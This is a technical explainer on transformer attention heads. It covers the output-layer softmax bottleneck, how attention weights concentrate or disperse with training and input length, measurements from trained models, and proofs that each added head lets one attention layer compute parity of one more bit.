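# Do multiple attention heads overcome the limits of a single softmax and make transformers easier to interpret?

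## What are attention heads, and what is the softmax bottleneck?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by passing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use some version of it. In each layer, several units called attention heads pass this information in parallel. Each head takes a weighted average across the positions in the sequence. The weights come from the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one.

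People usually give two reasons for having several heads. One is that several softmaxes can keep information that a single one would lose. The other is that separate heads make the network easier to understand, because a person can look at each head's weights and see what it picks out. Assessing either reason requires an exact account of what a head computes.

### What one head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the width of the model (512 in the original transformer). Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which treat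 each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token.

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the stream with three learned matrices. To produce its output at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can see. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the query and key vectors, gives a score for each pair of positions. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses the weights to average the values:

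$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ form the head's attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a position simply when it gives that position a large weight. In a model that writes text from left to right, a head can attend only to the current position and earlier ones. A mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where it passes back almost no training signal.

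### Two heads, worked through

Suppose a model with a width of four and two heads processes a sequence of four tokens, and we look at the query at the fourth. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that each head's queries, keys and values are single numbers and that both queries equal 1, so every score equals its key.

| Position | Head 1 score | Head 1 weight | Head 1 value | Head 2 score | Head 2 weight | Head 2 value |
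|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.79 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 2 |

In head 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 1, 7, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the weights in the table. The weighted average of head 1's values is 0.2 + 2.8 + 0 + 0.1 = 3.1. Head 2 attends mostly to the first position, and its average is 3.0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 3.5. A single head would have to use the same weights for both columns of values. With head 1's weights, the second column would average 0.8 instead of 3.5, because the large value at position 1 would get a weight of only about 0.1.

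The layer now has to turn these two results into something it can add to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues described this step as concatenation: stack the results of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by an output matrix. In the example the stacked vector is (3.1, 3.5), and the output matrix has four rows and two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3.1\\ 3.5\end{pmatrix} \;=\; 3.1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\\0\end{pmatrix} + 3.5\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix} \;=\; \begin{pmatrix}3.1\\3.5\\2.7\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

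The middle expression contains one term for each head. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the product can always be split this way. Cutting the output matrix into one block of columns per head turns the product into a sum, $W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$, in which each head has its own output matrix. Programmers prefer the concatenated form because computers handle one large multiplication more efficiently. The sum is more useful for understanding the layer because it shows that each head adds to the stream without using the results of other heads in the same layer. The contributions can still overlap, as in the third entry here, where head 1 adds 6.2 and head 2 subtracts 3.5.

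Elhage and colleagues also divided each head into two halves. The QK circuit, made up of the queries and keys, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, made up of the values and the output matrix, determines what the head writes once it attends there. The two are separate enough that if a researcher records a head's attention pattern and holds it fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

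The division also causes errors, which they often saw in small models whose only layer is an attention layer. Suppose a head looks back from the current token to an earlier "keep", and learns to make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. What it writes depends on "keep" and not on whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it also has to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

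### The reasons given in 2017

The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. Together the heads spanned the full width of 512, so they took about as much computation as one full-width head. Attention links any two positions in a fixed number of steps, however far apart they are, but Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging over positions causes "reduced effective resolution". They used several heads so that the model could draw on different positions for different parts of the representation at the same time. "With a single attention head, averaging inhibits this," they wrote. They offered no proof, but in their comparison of head counts, a model with one head per layer translated somewhat worse than one with eight.

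"Attention Is All You Need" attributes the limitation of a single head to averaging, which blurs together information from different positions. People often describe the problem differently, saying that a single softmax puts nearly all its weight on one or a few positions and misses the rest. These problems are nearly opposite, since a head with all its weight on one position blurs nothing, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

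They made the second claim more cautiously, writing that as a "side benefit" self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". They wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks" and that many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. They supported this with a few pictures in an appendix. One shows heads linking the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Another shows two heads that seem to connect "its" with the thing it refers to. The team selected these examples from the fifth of six layers. They did not count how many heads looked like this or test whether the translations depended on those heads.

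### The bottleneck in the output layer

The phrase "softmax bottleneck" comes from a separate argument about the softmax at a language model's output. After its last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector *h* with a learned vector $w_x$ for each token *x* in the vocabulary. The output softmax turns these dot products, called logits, into probabilities over the vocabulary, whereas the softmax in an attention head spreads weight over positions.

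Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, asked which sets of predictions such a layer can express. The layer's logits form a table with one row for every context (the text so far) and one column for every token. This table is the product of a matrix of final vectors and a matrix of token vectors, both of width *d*, so its rank, the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can build all the others, is at most *d*. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit in a row, which raises the rank by at most one, so the table of log-probabilities has a rank of at most *d* + 1. If the corresponding table for real language has a higher rank, the model must get at least one context wrong, whatever its weights.

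For example, with a width of one, each token has a single number, and its logit is *h* times that number. If three tokens have the numbers −1, 0 and 1, a positive *h* makes the third token the most likely and a negative *h* makes the first the most likely. The middle token can at best tie with the others, no matter how good the network that computes *h* is.

Yang and colleagues could not measure the rank of real language, but they argued that it must be high because small changes in context alter what can follow. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. Model widths at the time were in the hundreds, while vocabularies could reach a hundred thousand tokens.

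Their remedy was the mixture of softmaxes. The model computes *K* different final vectors for each context, runs each through its own softmax over the vocabulary, and averages the resulting probabilities with weights $\pi_k$ that also depend on the context:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \frac{e^{h_k \cdot w_x}}{\sum_{x'} e^{h_k \cdot w_{x'}}}$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not linear in the final vectors, so the limit on the rank no longer applies. In tests on a standard news corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000, an ordinary model of width 400 produced a table of rank 400, and a mixture model of width 280 produced one of rank 9,981. Predictions also improved, with perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) falling from 42.8 to 37.1 on a larger corpus. These models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one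 token at a time.

### Why more heads do not remove it

A mixture of softmaxes is much like multi-head attention: both compute several projections of the same vector, apply a separate softmax to each, and combine the results. *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (2020) formalizes this likeness by rewriting an attention layer as an equally weighted mixture of experts, each of which is the sum of all heads but one. A blog post, *Understanding the Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS)*, ends with the open question of whether transformers already use such a mixture inadvertently.

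Multiple attention heads do not remove the softmax bottleneck at the output layer. The sum of the heads' vectors goes into a residual stream of width *d*, so the output layer still receives one vector at each position and applies one softmax to it. Yang and colleagues called this case a "mixture of contexts", in which the model averages its *K* final vectors before the softmax. That average also has width *d*, so the formula reduces to the one for an ordinary softmax. When they trained such a model with a width of 280, its table had a rank of exactly 280. The blog post repeats the comparison on an untrained network with a width of 32 and a vocabulary of 1,000. Averaging up to five vectors left the measured rank at 34, and the post attributes the small excess to numerical error. Averaging the outputs of two softmaxes raised the rank to 629, and averaging the outputs of five raised it to 997.

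The mathematical result is stronger than these measurements because it holds whatever function the network below the output layer computes. Extra heads can give the model a better *h* for each context, but they cannot change the set of predictions that the output layer can make from vectors of the same width. Adding heads by making the whole model wider does raise the limit, but only because of the added width.

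### Does the output limit matter in current models?

Evidence since 2017 suggests that rank matters less than Yang and colleagues expected. In *Onóna*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) put a mixture of two softmaxes on a modern transformer with 142 million parameters. Its validation loss was slightly worse than the ordinary model's (2.824 against 2.807), and training was about a quarter slower. Perplexity fell sharply on one outside test and rose on another. Each design was trained only once, so small differences could be noise. The team's own design, which mixes two softmaxes built on separate token tables, lowered the loss by 0.020 in the same comparison. They suspect that the ordinary mixture does worse because both of its softmaxes train the one table that the model also uses for input.

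*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tests this more directly. The Pythia models have public training data, so Izzo could count which tokens actually followed about 84,000 contexts and search for the logits of rank 2,560 that best fit those counts. That rank is the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The resulting logits fit the counts far better than even the largest trained models did, so the limit on rank explains little of the models' error on that sample. But training involved about 300 billion predictions, and Izzo leaves open whether such a low rank would still be enough for many more contexts.

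There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the limit matters much. With a width of two, token vectors can lie around a circle, and an *h* that points at one of them makes that token the most likely. A longer *h* makes it more likely still. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that any width of at least two is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this result to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. But a narrow output layer cannot get the whole distribution right, down to the rare words.

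Godey and Artzi nevertheless think the output layer does harm in a different way, by weakening the error signal during training. The signal starts with one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the output layer compresses it into a vector of width *d* as it passes backwards. In five families of models, they found that this step loses 95 to 99% of the signal's size. To separate this problem from the limit on what a model can express, they invented a language in which every sequence repeats one symbol, which a transformer can represent perfectly. With a width of 576 and a vocabulary of 131,072, their model failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried. A mixture of softmaxes would not fix this, because anything computed from a vector of width *d* can send back only *d* numbers per position. More heads would not fix it either, because they are below the output layer and learn from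 the signal that gets through.

### Limits inside attention

Some writers now also use "softmax bottleneck" for problems within a head. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) describe the original meaning but also apply the term to a head's difficulty in keeping the tokens it selects distinct from the rest when it selects many. Reserving the term for the output layer avoids confusion, because the two limits that bear on the number of heads arise inside the heads. First, a head has only one set of weights for each query and applies it to every entry of the values. Second, its queries and keys are narrow, which restricts the patterns it can form. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) named this second limit the low-rank bottleneck in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*. Dividing a fixed width among more heads provides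 more sets of weights for each query but makes each head's queries and keys narrower.

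## Does a single softmax put its weight on few positions?

A single softmax can put nearly all its weight on one position, but it can also spread the weight over thousands. The outcome depends on how far the top score stands above the others and on how many others there are. If one score exceeds $n-1$ equal scores by a gap $g$, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}$$

For a gap of 5, $e^g$ is about 148, so the top position among 100 gets 148 / (148 + 99), or 0.60, of the weight. Among 10,000 positions, it gets only 0.015. The gap needed to give the top position half the weight is about ln *n*, which is 4.6 for 100 positions and 9.2 for 10,000.

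Two opposite effects can therefore act on the same head. Training can widen the gaps until most of the weight lies on one or a few positions, which is concentration. Longer inputs add competitors and push the weights towards uniform, which is dispersion. The usual measure of where a head stands between the two is the entropy of its weights:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

The entropy *H* of the attention weights is zero when one position has all the weight and ln *n* when all *n* positions share it equally. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives an effective number of positions, so equal weights on eight positions give an entropy of 2.08 and an effective number of 8. The effective number can be large even when one position dominates. For example, a head that gives half its weight to one position and spreads the other half evenly over 9,999 others has an effective number of about 200.

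### Why training favors a single position

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) proves that training can concentrate the weights even when the task does not require it. In the paper's simplified head, each position has a freely trainable score and value vector, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. The task is to make the output point in a fixed direction. The logistic loss, which is standard for yes-or-no classification, keeps falling as the output grows in that direction. Equal weights could solve this task as well as unequal ones, because the loss depends only on the weighted sum.

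Let $s_i$ be the weight of position *i*, and let $u_i$ be how far its value extends in the target direction. If training takes infinitely small steps and the target has length one, the scores and values change at these rates:

$$\dot a_i = \gamma\, s_i \Big(u_i - \sum_j s_j u_j\Big), \qquad \dot u_i = \gamma\, s_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the score, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that shrinks as the loss falls. The first equation means that a score rises if its value is more useful than the weighted average and falls if it is less useful. The second means that a value improves faster when its position has more weight. Suppose three positions start with equal weights and with *u* equal to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.2, so the first score rises, the second stays the same and the third falls. The first position now has the largest weight, so its value improves fastest, which lifts it further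 above the average and raises its score again.

The theorem assumes that all scores start at zero and that no two values start out equally useful. Then the order of the positions never changes, the gaps between their values keep growing, and the weight of the position that started slightly ahead tends to one. If the starting values are random, so is that position. The weight approaches one slowly, though. In an appendix, Varre and colleagues calculate that the other weights shrink like 1/(log *t*)², where *t* is training time, so squaring the training time cuts them only to about a quarter.

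How far the weights concentrate also depends on the loss. With squared error, the error signal shrinks exponentially fast, so the total push on the weights is finite and they concentrate only partly. They also concentrate less than in classification when the output has to match a target distribution. Language-model training resembles both classification and matching a distribution. Its loss is the many-class version of the logistic loss, but a context usually has several possible continuations, so the model cannot keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in one of them.

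Concentration also does no harm in this simplified head, because training can make any single value carry the whole answer. In a real head, the values come from different tokens and may hold different information. The proof therefore explains why weights might concentrate even when the task doesn't require it, but it doesn't show that a trained model would discard useful information.

The effect depends on how softmax makes positions compete. The comparison with the average in the first equation arises because the weights must sum to one. When Varre and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid or a ReLU, which set each weight separately, they did not see the same concentration. Dividing by a sum does not guarantee concentration, however. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores typically left the weight spread over several positions, while doing the same with squared scores could drive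 it onto a single position.

They then compared two language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention. Other researchers had matched the two models in settings and computation. They measured the average share of each head's weight that went to its top position, using 1,000 text samples of at most 256 tokens. The share was markedly larger for the softmax heads. Some of this weight goes to attention sinks, which are positions (often the first) that receive a large share whatever they contain, so a large share does not always mean that the position's content is relevant.

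Varre and colleagues used a small classification task to test how concentrated attention affects a model's predictions. Each input was a sequence of ten tokens from one of four separate sets, and the model had to name the set. Any one token was enough to identify the set, so a model could have used all ten. The researchers swapped the token with the largest weight for one from a differently labeled sequence. In a model with one layer and one softmax head, this swap easily reversed the prediction. The effect faded as they added heads and layers, and they attribute this to different heads concentrating on different tokens. The result supports the usual argument for using several heads, at least in a task where every token carries the same information.

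### What very large inputs do

Attention can also concentrate suddenly in a trained model when an input is much larger than anything in the training data. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. Their main model had 12 layers of eight heads. The training numbers came from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one. When a test sequence contained the value 70, the attention layer gave that value almost all the weight, so the model judged the whole sequence positive. The same models could correctly classify the individual numbers in such sequences, so the failure was in combining that information.

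This happens because these models represent each number by multiplying it by a fixed vector. A number 70 times larger therefore produces a vector 70 times longer, and longer vectors can produce much larger scores. Naim and colleagues say the problem starts when the top score is about 4 higher than the rest, which they say brings the top weight close to one. Their own formula shows that this holds only for short sequences. If all the other scores are exactly 4 lower, the top weight is 0.86 among 10 positions, 0.58 among 40 and 0.36 among 100.

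Language models instead look up each token's vector in a table, so a larger number does not automatically get a longer vector. Naim and colleagues did find large differences in vector length among ordinary text tokens, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model they fine-tuned on the task handled large numbers well. It failed instead on sequences longer than those it had trained on.

### Why longer inputs spread the weight

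Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that every softmax head must eventually disperse if its scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose that all scores lie between *m* and *M*, and call the spread *M* − *m* = $\delta$. The largest possible numerator in the softmax is $e^M$ and the smallest possible denominator is $n e^m$, so no weight can exceed $e^\delta / n$. Swapping the two limits gives the smallest possible weight:

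$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; a_i \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

If the scores stay within fixed limits as the input length *n* grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Veličković and colleagues showed that a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers keeps its scores within such limits, so the result applies to all its heads. Mudarisov and colleagues proved the same for any rule that divides a smooth positive function of each score by the sum of that function over all scores, as long as the function does not depend on *n*, so the result is not specific to the exponential.

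How soon the weights disperse depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of computer code and found average spreads of 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter one. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give any one position at most about 7% of its weight. But the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.78, and a head with that spread could give half its weight to one position among 2.6 million. The widest spread in the larger model was 32.74, with which a head could do the same among over 100 trillion positions. Although dispersion is certain as the input grows without bound, some heads could therefore avoid it at any practical length.

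To see the effect in training, the same team taught a model with a single head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy fell steadily as the test sets grew:

| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

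The head's weights were sharp at the set sizes it had trained on and became more uniform on larger sets. This dispersion may not explain the whole decline. In larger sets the head sometimes gave the highest score to the wrong item, and a sharper softmax would have put even more weight on that item. Larger random sets also tend to have runners-up closer to the top item, which makes the task harder.

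Language models show signs of the same problem. When Veličković and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model for the maximum of a list, the entropy of attention heads in its first layer rose as the list grew. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) names dispersion as the reason models get worse at finding the right document as more documents are added to the prompt.

The lemma applies to one trained model on inputs of different lengths, though, and a model trained on longer inputs can learn wider gaps. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every test length. Dispersion is therefore most serious when inputs are much longer than those the model was trained on.

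### How many positions can one head keep apart?

Mudarisov and colleagues tried to measure this in GPT-2. They took the *N* positions with the largest weights and added up their weighted token vectors to get a sum *s*. They then added up the distances between *s* and the weighted vectors of all the positions left out:

$$\tilde d = \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{top } N} \lVert a_i x_i - s \rVert$$

For comparison, they estimated the distance expected if the *N* positions were chosen at random. They ran the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 144 heads, on chapters of *War and Peace* and looked for the smallest *N* at which a statistical test could no longer distinguish the two distances. That *N* was about 6% of the tokens, or roughly 60 in an input of 1,024. They concluded that a head discriminates well only while the set it selects is a small fraction of the input.

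The measure does not show that a head loses the information in the other 94%. Part of the decline is built into it, as their own upper bound makes clear. If the selected positions have total weight *A*, the longest selected vector has length *R*, and *D* is the largest distance between a selected and an unselected vector, then

$$\tilde d \;\le\; (1-A)\,D + R\,\big[A\,(n-N) - (1-A)\big]$$

As *N* approaches *n*, the selected weight *A* approaches one and both terms approach zero. The distance therefore falls to zero even in a head that gives nearly all its weight to a single token, because no positions are left out.

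We can also infer little from the distance about what later layers can recover. A head adds up the weighted values at all positions and never has to separate a selected group from the rest. Averaging can erase the difference between inputs that are far apart. For example, equal weights on the values 0 and 10 give 5, and so do equal weights on 5 and 5. But a later layer may be able to distinguish two outputs that are close together.

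Mudarisov and colleagues also counted how many of the selected positions had weighted vectors closer to *s* than any unselected position did. The share fell as *N* grew to about 16 and then settled between 70% and 85%. They used this to argue for several heads, since three heads that each capture 80% of the important tokens independently would together miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. This assumes independence, and heads that tend to miss the same tokens would gain much less. The count also measures closeness to a sum, so a position that fails the test may still have affected the output.

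### How concentrated are heads in trained models?

Measurements in language models show both extremes, sometimes in the same model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, studied two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. They looked at retrieval heads, the minority of heads that fetch relevant content from far back in the text, and counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of a head's weight:

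| Head | 32K tokens of input | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |

At 64K tokens, the most diffuse of these heads needed more than a thousand times as many tokens as the most concentrated one. The concentrated head showed no sign of dispersing as the input grew. The number of tokens the diffuse head needed nearly tripled as the input became four times longer, so it fell as a share of the input.

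The same kind of head can also behave differently from one query to the next. In one long passage, a retrieval head spread its weight for the word "Galápagos" over many related words, and it took about 8,000 tokens to cover 90% of the weight. When the task was to find a single planted fact, two tokens held 96.6% of the weight. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes one group of heads whose entropy varies with the query and another whose entropy stays below about 0.00001 on every query, so that all positions but one share less than a millionth of the weight.

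Layers also differ in how concentrated their attention is. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports average entropies for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on a question-answering benchmark, ranging from 1.0 to 1.4 in the most concentrated layers and from 2.3 to 2.8 in the most diffuse ones. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 3 to 4 effective positions in the concentrated layers and about 10 to 16 in the diffuse ones. The diffuse layers were early and middle ones, and their heads differed from one another more than the heads in the concentrated layers did.

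Early layers tend to be diffuse in other models too. *ProxyAttn* (2025) finds a very dense first layer in a model reading long texts. In BERT, an older model that reads a whole sentence at once, *A Mathematical Theory of Top-$k$ Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) finds flatter heads in early layers and several sharply peaked ones in the middle. BERT's inputs in that test averaged only 15 tokens, so the 11 positions needed to cover nearly all the weight were most of the sentence. But depth alone does not determine the pattern. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) finds that two Qwen3 models with the same number of layers and heads but different widths have very similar maps of entropy by layer and head, while a small Llama model has a different one.

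Low entropy can also hide a diffuse pattern, because a head that gives most of its weight to an attention sink has low entropy however widely it spreads the rest. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) excludes the sinks and sorts the remaining weight of each of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into categories by where it goes, such as the previous token, a matching bracket or an earlier copy of the current token. In the median head, the largest category held less than a quarter of the remaining weight.

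### Are a few positions enough?

Removing the low-weight positions tests more directly whether they matter. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept only the *N* largest weights for every query in every head and set the others to zero, in nine language models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Keeping relatively small sets of the largest weights left the models' predictions close to normal, while keeping random sets of the same size did much more damage. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) similarly reports that 1% of the attention scores is generally enough for 95% of normal performance on several benchmarks, though tasks with higher attention entropy needed more of the scores.

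The removal experiments also show that the earlier distance measures are a poor guide to whether a head has kept what the model needs. As *N* varied, sets with clearer geometric separation often did more harm to predictions.

The necessary sets did grow with the input. When Mudarisov, Burtsev and State extended the text from 256 to 2,048 tokens while scoring the same final words, the models needed more positions, though a smaller fraction of the total. Because useful information in the extra text could explain the increase, they ran a second test that kept one relevant fact fixed and surrounded it with up to 4,000 tokens of background. In several models the necessary set still grew substantially. Each background token became less likely to outrank the fact, but there were so many more of them that the fact's rank still fell.

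Some of the low-weight positions matter only because of their combined weight. Removing them shrinks the head's output as well as changing its content. Scaling the remaining weights back up to sum to one often greatly reduced the number of positions the models needed. If the average of the discarded values is close to the average of the kept ones, rescaling restores most of the output. In such cases a head can spread its weight over thousands of positions without drawing much distinct information from them.

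A softmax puts its weight on few positions when its top scores exceed the rest by clearly more than the logarithm of the number of competing positions. Some heads meet this condition on every query, others only when the text contains a clear match, and many diffuse heads rarely meet it. Those diffuse heads probably lose information more by averaging many positions together than by attending to too few. Vaswani and colleagues identified this averaging problem in 2017.

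## What can two heads compute that one head cannot?

Averaging can give two different inputs the same output, and no later computation can distinguish them using that output alone. With equal weights, the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do two copies of (0.5, 0.5). A second head that weights the positions three to one separates them, because it outputs (0.75, 0.25) for the first input and (0.5, 0.5) for the second.

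Using unequal weights in a single head would only move the problem to other inputs. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, the head would output (0.75, 0.25) for the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also for two copies of (0.75, 0.25).

A language model can often avoid such collisions, because its vocabulary is finite and training can choose the values. For example, if each token's value were 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, a head with equal weights would output each token's exact share of the text. The hard part is then using that output. Hsu and Xu (2026) point out in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* that one head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function if the head is wide or precise enough. So a proof that one head cannot do something must restrict the width, the precision or the computation after the head. Several proofs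 from 2026 allow only a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of the output's coordinates with a threshold.

### The smallest example

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose two heads read the same pair of bits, and both use each bit as its own value. One head gives a 1 three times the attention weight of a 0, so when the bits differ it outputs (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75. The other gives a 0 three times the weight of a 1, so it outputs 0.25.

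| Input | Head favoring 1s | Head favoring 0s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the head that favors 1s computes OR (at least one bit is 1). With a threshold of 0.9, it computes AND (both bits are 1). No threshold makes it compute XOR (exactly one bit is 1), because its output for mixed inputs falls between its outputs for 00 and 11. The difference between the two heads' outputs is larger for mixed inputs than for 00 or 11, so applying a threshold of 0.25 to that difference gives XOR.

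Wider value vectors do not help a single head. It outputs the value vector for 0 on 00, the value vector for 1 on 11, and a weighted average of the two on a mixed input. That average lies on the line segment between the two vectors. A linear readout gives every point on the segment a score between the scores of its ends, so no threshold can put the mixed inputs on one side and both 00 and 11 on the other.

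This geometric argument assumes that the head ignores position. If it does not, 01 and 10 can produce different outputs, and neither has to lie on the segment. Viswanathan (2026), in *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR?*, gave a short proof that covers this case too. Take the readout's score minus its threshold and multiply it by the denominator of the softmax, which is positive and so leaves the sign unchanged. The product, *G*, consists of a term that depends on the first bit, a term that depends on the second, and a constant. Therefore

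$$G(0,0) + G(1,1) = G(0,1) + G(1,0)$$

because each side contains the same terms. To compute XOR, neither term on the left could be positive and both terms on the right would have to be, which is impossible.

### One more bit, one more head

The same multiplication shows what one head can compute from any number of bits. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* that a single head with a linear readout computes exactly the linear threshold functions. Such a function, for example a majority vote, gives each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and compares the total with a threshold. Their model has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. Its input is *n* bits followed by a fixed query token, and the readout uses the output at that token.

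A bit has only two possible values, so each position's term in the softmax can be written as a constant plus a multiple of the bit. After the readout, the head therefore contributes a ratio of two weighted sums:

$$\frac{b + A_1x_1 + \dots + A_nx_n}{d + C_1x_1 + \dots + C_nx_n}$$

The denominator is always positive, so comparing this ratio with a threshold is equivalent to comparing a weighted sum of the bits with zero. Conversely, dividing any weighted sum of the bits by $1 + x_1 + \dots + x_n$ preserves its sign, and a head can produce the resulting ratio.

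A second head adds a second ratio. In the XOR example, if *c* is the number of 1s, the heads output 3*c*/(2 + 2*c*) and *c*/(6 − 2*c*). Their difference is

$$\frac{3c}{2+2c} - \frac{c}{6-2c} = \frac{8c\,(2-c)}{(2+2c)(6-2c)}$$

The numerator is now quadratic in *c*, so it can be zero at both ends and positive in between. Each additional head can raise the degree by one.

Parity extends XOR to more bits. It is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that *k* heads with a linear readout can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of *k* + 1 bits, no matter how wide the heads are or how precise the arithmetic is.

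The proof that *k* heads cannot compute the parity of *k* + 1 bits starts by multiplying the readout's score by the denominators of all *k* heads. The result is a sum of products, each with *k* factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product ignores at least one of the *k* + 1 bits. The next step is to add up this result over all possible inputs, with a plus sign when the number of 1s is even and a minus sign when it is odd. Flipping the bit that a product ignores leaves the product unchanged but reverses its sign in the sum, so the inputs cancel in pairs and the total is zero. If the readout computed parity correctly, all the signed terms would have the same sign and the total could not be zero.

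For the positive half, they choose the heads so that head *j* has the denominator *c* + *j*, where *c* is again the number of 1s. Suitable numerators then make the sum change sign every time *c* increases by one. For three bits, one such sum is

$$\frac{6.5625}{c+1} - \frac{39.375}{c+2} + \frac{43.3125}{c+3} - 1$$

where the −1 comes from the readout's threshold. The sum is positive when the number of 1s is even and negative when it is odd:

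| Number of 1s | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Sum, including −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | −19.69 | 14.44 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 3.28 | −13.13 | 10.83 | −0.016 |
| 2 | 2.19 | −9.84 | 8.66 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 1.64 | −7.88 | 7.22 | −0.016 |

With two 1s, contributions as large as 9.84 cancel to leave 0.006. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. A solution that depends on such close cancellation is also sensitive to small errors in the weights.

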